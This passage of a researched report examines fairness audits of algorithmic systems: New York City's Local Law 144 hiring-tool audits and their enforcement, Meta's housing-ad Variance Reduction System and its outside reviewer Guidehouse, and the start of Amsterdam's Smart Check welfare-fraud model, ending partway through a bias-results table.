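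The department's first draft compared the groups' average scores, and its second draft, in December 2022, replaced the average with the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither measure detects bias reliably. In their simplest counterexample, two groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 50, but one curve is narrower. If the standard deviation is 6 for group A and 14 for group B, half of each group still scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1, and the averages are also equal.

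Suppose an employer interviews only people who score above 60. About 5% of group A and 24% of group B get interviews, so group A's impact ratio is 0.20. At a cut-off of 40, about 95% of group A and 76% of group B get interviews, and group B has the lower ratio, 0.80. The same tool disadvantages group A when employers are selective and group B when they are lenient, and an audit at the median would detect neither disadvantage.

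Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for about 77,000 candidates from a recruitment company that used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. The company had trained ten models, which gave 20 combinations of model and protected characteristic. The median and the company's actual cut-off put every group on the same side of the 0.8 line in 16 combinations, but not in the other four. Three of those four were among the cases a regulator would care about most, because a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the actual cut-off but not at the median. For one model, for example, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the actual cut-off. In the fourth case, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the median.

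The final rule, published in April 2023, kept the median. It added a requirement that the summary show the number of applicants and the scoring rate for each group, so readers can at least estimate the margin of error. Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, wanted auditors to combine the ratios at every possible cut-off. They concede that using the employer's own cut-off is better if it is known. That seems the obvious solution for an employer that audits its own data, and it would require no new statistics.

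### What the auditor need not check

The rule specifies the arithmetic precisely, but Cen and Alur point out that it leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could apparently comply just by calculating the required ratios from a spreadsheet supplied by the vendor.

The first uncertainty is where the spreadsheet came from. Auditors must normally use historical data from real use of the tool, but the rule doesn't say how recent the data must be or whether they must come from New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, doubted that the data in some published audits came from the city because of the population breakdowns. They run an audit firm, Eticas, and say reliance on the auditee's data is a common problem in their work.

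If there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that isn't historical. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the published audit reports relied on test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores can't show how the real tool treats people, but they will usually produce reassuring ratios if the sample is large enough.

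Missing demographic data affects far more audits. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined lacked this information for some applicants. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must report how many applicants have missing data but can leave them out of the calculations.

Adding 500 people of unknown sex to the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women shows how much this could matter. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 150/1,500, or 10%, and their impact ratio would be 0.50. If it selected all 500, the ratio would be about 2.17. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong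 to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow these bounds with little effort by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it selected 90 of the 500, the women's ratio could be no higher than about 1.10, with the men's rate held fixed. The lower bound would rise only from 0.50 to 0.53, because nearly all of the unknown applicants it rejected could still be women, so the audit still couldn't rule out serious bias.

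An audit that combines data from many users of the same tool can hide an individual employer's results. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose a large employer selects 180 of 900 men and 180 of 900 women, while a small one selects 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. The combined selection rates are 0.19 for women and 0.21 for men, a ratio of about 0.90. The small employer can post that ratio although its own is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted.

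An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department reasonably wanted to avoid unreliable figures for tiny groups, but a percentage is a poor way to do that. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 19,000. In the "culture fit" example, the auditor must include the groups of four people because they are above the threshold.

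New Yorkers of two or more races make up about 3.4% of the city's population, but the men and the women, counted separately, are each below 2%, according to census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite. The auditor still has to publish an excluded group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves.

Finally, the audited version may not be the one in use. The rule doesn't require a version number. Employers do have to publish the date of first use, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find it for 86% of the audits. The hiring vendor releases 26 versions a year, so an employer could comply with an audit of a version that the vendor replaced eleven months ago. Fairness can be checked more often than once a year. Under a court settlement, for example, Meta has had to measure the fairness of its housing advertisements continuously.

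### How many employers publish audits

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers what the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

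These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

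There is better evidence that some employers withhold results. For a companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed people who conduct these audits. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the rule's threshold.

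Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues estimate that a year of non-compliance costs at most $547,500, while a published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The auditors they interviewed gave second-hand accounts of unnamed clients and might gain from stricter enforcement. But the researchers also knew of an employer that had removed an audit with low ratios from its website, which is consistent with those accounts.

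According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors select favourable data. *Auditing the Audits* describes signs of poor workmanship in the audits. More than half of them had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires.

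Published audits remained rare. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues' count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

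Gerchick and colleagues also found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas the earlier study found only nine such ratios in 386. Most of the difference probably arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. A full audit modelled on the rule's example has 23 ratios. If each had a 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would have at least one. Some of the low ratios will reflect real disparities and others will be due to chance variation in small groups, but readers often can't tell which from the published summaries.

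### The state comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had identified one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems.

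Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and could win work from stricter enforcement. The 17 problems are potential violations, so some might disappear on investigation. Even so, the gap between 17 and one is too large for borderline cases to explain. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had posted audits, so neither review covered employers that had posted none.

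The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system. They called 311, the city's information line, and posed as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. An auditor who only read the complaints procedure would have missed these failures.

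The complaints system would have been a weak control even if every call had reached the right office, because applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them, let alone whether the law covers that tool. The small number of complaints is therefore very poor evidence that employers comply. The department nevertheless told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

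Of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found. An employer that publishes nothing therefore still has little reason to expect an investigation. Wright and colleagues had read the law as not letting the department investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that the department could.

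The City Council has since ordered the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). The law sets no deadline for finishing the study and doesn't amend Local Law 144. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still listed the comptroller's findings among the main developments for employers to watch. If the comptroller repeated the test calls and the review of posted audits, the public could learn whether the promised changes had worked.

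### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of audit, called a criterion audit, which they have used for this law. The auditor states whether the system meets each condition on a published list. The auditor first learns how the tool works, then reviews the documents the auditee submits, verifies the evidence, publishes a report with a formal opinion, and issues a certificate.

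Their criteria for Local Law 144 have three parts. The first, on the calculation, requires the auditee to define the tool, describe the data, justify its choice of what counts as a good outcome (such as an interview or a job offer), and address uncertainty and statistical significance. The second, on governance, requires that somebody be responsible for the risk of bias, have real influence over changes to the product, and show evidence of having done the job. The third requires a risk assessment. If the assessment includes the page-order problem described earlier, the auditor should question a ratio that ignores it.

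This would fix several of the weaknesses above. An auditor could hardly accept random numbers as a proper description of the data, and the auditee would have to disclose accurately how uncertain a ratio based on 80 applicants is. But the auditor would still depend heavily on the auditee's evidence, and the certificate would go out of date just as quickly when the vendor released a new version. The published criteria also don't set a minimum impact ratio, so a tool could presumably pass with a ratio of 0.5 if the auditee had calculated and disclosed it correctly.

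A certificate marked "pass" could therefore mislead people more than a bare table of results would. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that announced passes even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anyone. They still favour clear verdicts, provided auditors publish the rules for reaching them.

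Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that the regulator pick a small share of audited systems at random and run each one alongside its developers and auditors. This would address the dependence on the auditee's data, which the criterion audit leaves largely in place. But the share couldn't be very small, because five per cent of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found would be about two, which probably wouldn't worry many vendors.

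### The case for a weak disclosure rule

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it has made evidence public. Gerchick and colleagues have released the results of all 116 audits as an open dataset. All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, which suggests that a vendor who checks only for sex bias would miss most of the problems. Researchers could also discover the audit built on random numbers because its author had to explain the data in public. Only customers would have seen the same work in a confidential SOC 2 report.

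The law may also change what employers do before they publish anything. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers pause, measure and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. Whether that helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters were, which the law doesn't require employers to measure.

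The dataset can't show whether discrimination has fallen, because employers with bad results have a reason to stay out of it and nobody knows how many covered tools exist. Wright and colleagues would reduce employers' discretion by extending the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the output. They would also require employers to file audits in a common format in one public repository. These changes would cost little compared with the audits and would let researchers follow the same tool from year to year without spending hundreds of hours searching careers pages.

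## Meta's housing-ad settlement and its outside reviewer

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice set numerical targets for how evenly the company shows housing ads to men and women and to people of different races. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked every four months whether Meta had met them. The settlement was much stricter than New York's hiring law, which has no pass mark and no routine checks. Researchers who later tested Meta's system by buying their own ads found that it made delivery more even, as the settlement required, but that fewer people saw the ads.

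### From choosing an audience to delivering the ad

The dispute began in 2016, when ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audience. The federal housing department filed a complaint against the company in 2018 and a formal charge in 2019. The same year, Meta settled a separate lawsuit by limiting the targeting options for housing ads.

Disparities can still arise when an advertiser chooses a neutral audience. Whenever Meta has a chance to show somebody an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

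total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If the model predicts that women will click on an ad for a flat more often than men, the ad will win more auctions to be shown to women, even if the landlord asked Meta to show it to everyone.

The Justice Department sued Meta over ad targeting and delivery in June 2022 and filed an agreed settlement the same day. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054, and stopped using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also promised to build the Variance Reduction System, which would make the audience that saw a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it.

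Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares their demographic makeup with that of the eligible audience. A machine-learning model then raises or lowers the ad's bid in later auctions to correct any imbalance. The model receives a numerical summary of the potential viewer and the latest measurement of the imbalance, but not anyone's sex or race. Advertisers can't see these adjustments or what they cost.

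The settlement left the targets for Meta and the department to agree on later. While Meta prepared its proposal, it had to brief the department every month on its tests of the system, and the settlement would have lapsed if the two sides had failed to agree. The final targets therefore probably reflect what Meta's system could achieve at least as much as anyone's view of how much disparity is acceptable. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the judge in a letter on 9 January 2023 that the two sides had agreed on targets. Their agreement extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

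### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio, variance and coverage

All the targets count impressions. An impression is one display of an ad, so a person who sees the same ad five times accounts for five. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in those 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the housing ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two:

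variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios are 50% for men and 50% for women, but men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|), or 0.1. Meta would have to move one impression in ten from women to men to match the eligible audience. The settlement's looser threshold is 10%, so this ad just meets it. An impact ratio calculated from impressions would be 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

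Weighting by past impressions makes heavy users count for more. If an eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women use Facebook more and see 60% of all ads, an ad that delivers 40% of its impressions to men and 60% to women has a variance of zero. The weighting is defensible because people who are rarely online are hard to reach, but it builds existing differences in usage into the definition of fair delivery.

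Under the formula, an ad can also meet the target while excluding a small group entirely. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% and never see the ad, the variance can be as low as 0.1, which still meets the 10% threshold. Nothing suggests that Meta's ads were delivered this way, but the target would have allowed it.

Sex and race also have separate targets, so an ad can meet both while missing everyone of a particular sex and race. If Black men, Black women, white men and white women each have an eligible ratio of 25%, and the ad goes only to Black men and white women in equal numbers, the variance is zero for both sex and race even though no Black woman has seen the ad. The Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, family status and national origin, which the system doesn't measure.

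Coverage is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a threshold. The table gives the coverage Meta had to reach at each stage and its results for September to December 2023.

| Measure | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | From December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ads with at least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
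| Race, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| **Ads with more than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

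### What Guidehouse did

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice, and the judge would have chosen the reviewer if the two sides had disagreed. The reviewer could not have previously worked on the case for either side. If Meta and the reviewer disagreed about what information the reviewer needed, Meta and the department had to resolve the dispute or take it to the court. These safeguards are better than New York's, where the employer simply hires an auditor.

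Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) describes the review for September to December 2023. Meta supplied a table of aggregated data showing, for each housing ad, how many impressions each group in the eligible audience had received in the past 30 days and how many impressions of the ad each group had received. Guidehouse calculated the variance of every ad and the coverage at each threshold. All eight of its coverage figures matched Meta's to the first decimal place and were above the targets.

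Guidehouse re-performed only the last step. That would have exposed a mistake in Meta's arithmetic, but if Meta's table had put impressions in the wrong group, Guidehouse would have repeated the error and still found a difference of zero.

To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse needed data on individual users, which it didn't have, so it created a million fictional users, each with a surname, a postal code and a sex. It also created 1,000 fictional ads that ran for ten days. Meta ran this data through its process 30 times, and Guidehouse compared the results with its own calculations.

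Among other steps, Guidehouse tested how Meta estimates race. Meta doesn't ask users about their race, so it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which takes a person's surname and where they live and calculates the probability that they belong to each group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability reaches 50%. Guidehouse's counts for each group differed from Meta's by at most about 0.02%. This is good evidence that Meta ran the method correctly, but it doesn't show how often the method assigns people to the right group.

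The fictional data also showed how much random noise Meta adds to its counts to protect privacy. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 1.56% to 10.79% across the 30 runs, although the underlying data never changed. On average the noise raised the variance slightly, so it probably hurt Meta's results a little. Guidehouse's later report, also called *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), found that noise could have the opposite effect for ads with few impressions, but still judged the method reasonable.

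### A fault the review uncovered

Guidehouse's questions led Meta to find a fault in the live system. To estimate the eligible ratio, Meta samples up to 6,000 users from each ad's eligible audience. An alarm is supposed to go off if more than 1% of requests in a day return less than three-quarters of the users requested. From 24 November to 31 December 2023, about 10% of samples fell below that three-quarters threshold, but no alarm went off. This was a failure of operating effectiveness, and an auditor who only recalculated the coverage figures would have missed it.

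Guidehouse concluded that the fault didn't affect compliance. It treated every ad with a sample of fewer than 385 users as having failed, recalculated the coverage, and scaled the effect up to the full four months. This lowered coverage by at most 0.13 percentage points, while Meta's narrowest margin over a target was 1.2 points.

This was a sensible test, but 385 is a questionable cut-off. It is the usual sample size for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence:

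1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

A five-point error is as large as the stricter variance threshold. If the true eligible ratio is 50% women but a sample of 385 puts it at 55%, an ad with perfectly even delivery will appear to have a 5% variance. For a sample of 6,000, the margin of error is about 1.3 points. Sampling errors probably hurt Meta more often than they helped, because random error tends to increase the measured variance. In the fictional data, sampling reduced coverage for race at the 5% threshold from 61.3% to 58.3%.

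Meta seems to have fixed the fault. In the report for May to August 2024, Guidehouse found that more than 99.9% of samples were at least three-quarters of the requested size. Coverage for race among ads with at least 300 impressions had also risen to 83.8% at the 10% threshold and 64.0% at the 5% threshold.

### What Guidehouse could not check

Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and saw no data on individual users, so it could not confirm that the impressions in Meta's table had gone to the people Meta listed. Imana and colleagues make this criticism and add that Guidehouse received no information on costs. They describe its work as recalculating figures from Meta's data, which understates it, because the work also included tests on fictional users. But those tests could only show how Meta's process handled data that Guidehouse had supplied, and Meta used a target of 5,000 users in them instead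 of the 6,000 it used in practice.

Meta also supplied the list of ads. The settlement required Meta to report how many housing ads its checks had missed, but the steps in Guidehouse's method did not include testing whether the list was complete. In 2023 the figures covered only ads that started and finished within the same four-month period, which left out long campaigns and shorter ones that ran across the end of a period. Meta planned to relax this rule from 2024.

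The settlement weights each user by impressions of "any ads", but Guidehouse describes the weights as impressions of any housing ads. The difference is unexplained and may only be a slip in the wording. If it isn't, it matters a lot, because a baseline of past housing ads would include any bias in how Meta had delivered them. If women had unfairly received 60% of housing ads last month, giving them 60% this month would count as a perfect result.

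Finally, Guidehouse compared coverage with the targets, not with what coverage would have been without the system. Meta could in principle have met some targets without changing anything. Measuring the system's effect required running ads with and without it.

### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues did this with tools available to any advertiser. They ran two copies of each ad and labelled only one as a housing ad, which switched the system on for that copy. Running real housing ads without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six ads on other subjects: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

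The researchers drew their audiences from public voter records in North Carolina. Each audience had 30,000 people, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but it reports their region. For the tests on race, the researchers chose Black voters from some regions and white voters from others so they could infer race from location. They ran each of the six ads on three audiences for race and three for sex, which made 36 pairs of ad and audience.

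The system greatly reduced the variance by race, from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For example, the researchers expected the hair-product ad to go mainly to Black women. Black users received about 60% to 65% of its impressions without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

For sex, the system had less to correct. Even without it, the variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, or 83%, which is above the 78.3% target for housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Six ads on other subjects can't represent all housing ads, but this suggests that the system contributed less to Meta's good results for sex than the table implies.

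The study's result for race may be slightly too favorable. According to Guidehouse's figures, about 82% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% threshold. If the study's ads had been typical and independent, the chance of all 18 meeting it would have been 0.823^18, or about 3%. One likely reason for the result is that Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran under the system. This assumes that the system works on average, and it makes those ads look closer to the baseline than they may have been.

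The estimate is unlikely to be far off, though. The estimated eligible ratio was 42% Black users to 58% white users. When the researchers checked how many people on each list Meta had matched to an account, the matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white. An error of a few points could change how many ads were below 5%, but it couldn't explain a shift of nearly 20 points for the hair-product ad.

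Using regions to infer race can introduce another error, because an ad might do better in some regions than in others. Earlier researchers addressed this by repeating their tests with the regions swapped. Imana and colleagues skipped this step to save money, reasoning that swapping had made little difference before.

### Fewer people at a higher price

The system also had drawbacks that Guidehouse was never asked to measure. For the same budget, the copy that ran under the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average than the other copy. Each person cost 12.02% more to reach, so Meta had passed the cost of compliance on to advertisers.

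These figures don't depend on the estimated eligible ratios, but a single pair is weak evidence. Its two copies ran on separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, and one audience may have faced more competition from other advertisers. However, the researchers drew the audiences at random, and most of the 36 pairs differed in the same direction. Whether the figures apply to large campaigns is less certain, because a system that takes a few hours to start working may behave differently over a month than over a day. The housing label may also change delivery in other ways that outsiders can't see.

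The extra cost is a particular concern because of levelling down, the term philosophers and lawyers use for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Suppose an ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, and the eligible ratios are equal. If Meta cuts the women's impressions to 400 and leaves the men's alone, the variance drops from 0.1 to zero, and Meta meets the target without showing the ad to any more men. The settlement doesn't forbid this, because its targets depend only on each group's share of the impressions.

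Imana and colleagues found some evidence of levelling down in practice. They examined six pairs of the hair-product ad in detail, and in four pairs both groups they compared saw less of the ad under the system. After publication they corrected an error in the figures for men, but they say the error didn't affect their conclusions. Six pairs of one ad can't show how common levelling down is among housing ads.

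*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators that draws on the study, argues that levelling down benefits no group. This is slightly too strong for housing, because only one household can rent a particular flat. If 600 women and 400 men see the ad and all are equally likely to get the flat, the chance that a man gets it is 40%. If levelling down cuts the number of women to 400, that chance rises to 50%, although no more men have seen the ad. The guide's argument is much stronger for mortgages and home insurance, which the settlement also covers, because one customer doesn't usually take another's place.

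Counting impressions creates a similar loophole. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half the impressions and the variance is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, and requiring that total impressions don't fall. Both would be easy to add to the targets, and Meta already reports reach to advertisers.

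They also show that the higher cost was avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, they split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority, this reached more people in each group than one $20 campaign under Meta's system. Ordinary advertisers couldn't easily do this, because they seldom know their audience's race and Meta doesn't let them target housing ads by sex. Meta could split the budget for them using the race estimates it already makes. The researchers present the split budget as a demonstration that better methods exist, not as a finished solution, and equal budgets wouldn't guarantee equal impressions.

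### Which ads may miss the threshold

Coverage counts every ad equally, however many people see it. At the 10% threshold for race, the target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions is 81%, so 19% of ads may exceed the threshold by any amount. Suppose Meta runs 100 housing ads, of which 81 get 1,000 impressions each and 19 get 16,000 each. Meta could leave all 19 of the larger ads above the threshold and still meet the target, although they account for 79% of impressions (304,000 of 385,000).

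Imana and colleagues made this calculation with real ad sizes, using a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024 with 1.3 billion total impressions. The largest 19% of ads accounted for about 1.03 billion impressions, or 78.9%. Exempting a random 19% of ads would leave out only about 19% of impressions. At the 5% threshold, where 39% of ads may miss, exempting the largest 39% would leave out 90.3% of impressions.

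Political ads may have a different mix of sizes from housing ads, so the true figure could be well above or below 78.9%. The researchers argue that the pattern of many small ads and a few very large ones is probably similar. They say the settlement allows this outcome, not that Meta produced it. Guidehouse's results are slight evidence that Meta didn't, because coverage was a little higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all those with at least 300. But the comparison is inconclusive, since an ad with 1,100 impressions is still tiny.

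Guidehouse could have tested this concern without new data, because its table listed the impressions of each ad. It could have calculated the percentage of all impressions that came from ads within the threshold. If that percentage had been close to the ordinary coverage figure, the concern would largely have disappeared.

### Employment and credit ads

Meta extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023, although the settlement covered only housing. These ads have no agreed targets, and Guidehouse doesn't review them. Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad under the employment and credit labels, using three audiences. Black users received about 55% to 60% of the impressions in these reruns, compared with 43% to 44% under the housing label and 60% to 65% with no label. The variance was still above 10% in every rerun.

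This is a small test of one ad, and it doesn't show why the results were weaker. Meta may have allowed larger gaps for employment and credit ads, or the system may not work as well for them. Still, the system performed best in the one area where Meta had a legal duty to meet targets and an outside firm checked the results. An employer who read that Meta had extended the system to job ads would reasonably have expected similar results.

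### Meta's position and the end of oversight

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the system makes the audience that sees an ad more closely reflect the eligible audience. He said that estimating race from surnames and census data, with added noise, protects users' privacy. He cited Guidehouse's reports as confirmation that Meta had met the agreed standards. He acknowledged that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving, but said Meta could not wait for a consensus before acting.

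Most of this is accurate. The study by Imana and colleagues supports Meta's central claim about housing ads, and the Justice Department agreed to every target they criticise. Meta can fairly say that it did what it promised. But the promise was about shares of impressions, and neither Austin's statement nor Guidehouse's reports show that more people from any group saw housing ads. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the findings on reach and cost.

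The settlement's schedule calls for a report every four months until June 2026, which would make about ten. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so Guidehouse may have written others since.

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta's duty to run the system, the reviews and the court's power to enforce the targets all ended that day. The two sides could have asked the judge for an extension, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, showed no filing after January 2023. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still uses the system. The Fair Housing Act still applies,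 and the department gave up only the claims it had when the settlement took effect, so it could presumably sue over later conduct.

Outsiders could check fairly cheaply whether the system is still running. At the budgets Imana and colleagues used, repeating their 18 tests on race would cost about $720 in advertising. If the housing label no longer affected who saw the ads, Meta would need to explain why.

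## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, from bias testing to live pilot

Amsterdam spent about four years on Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city found bias in the first version, corrected it, and won approval from several reviewers. In 2023 it ran the corrected model on live applications and found bias against different groups. Amsterdam ran this live test itself, whereas outsiders had to buy ads to learn what Meta's system did in use. The city ended the project because of the results and later helped journalists analyse them.

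### What Smart Check did

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Pulitzer Center republished this article, the main one from an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

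The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Investigators received any application that scored above 0.56. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned which features were associated with errors in those cases.

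Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and essentially adds them up. Staff could therefore see which facts had raised a score, but this didn't show that the score was right. The city had good reason to avoid a model nobody could explain. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which authorities used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

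### Safeguards and outside reviews

The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and records that the city relied on the national audit office's framework for government algorithms. A flag alone could not lead to a rejection. One employee checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

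The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Deloitte's contract cost €35,000. The Pulitzer Center article doesn't say which criteria Deloitte applied. If the three approved the project before the pilot, they could not have judged how the model treated live applicants.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city to drop the experiment. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some features, including age, but continued the experiment.

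### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city tried the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and decided which flags were wrong.

The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. It reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so the burden should fall evenly across groups. The table gives the first model's results on this and three other measures, as reported in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

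| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
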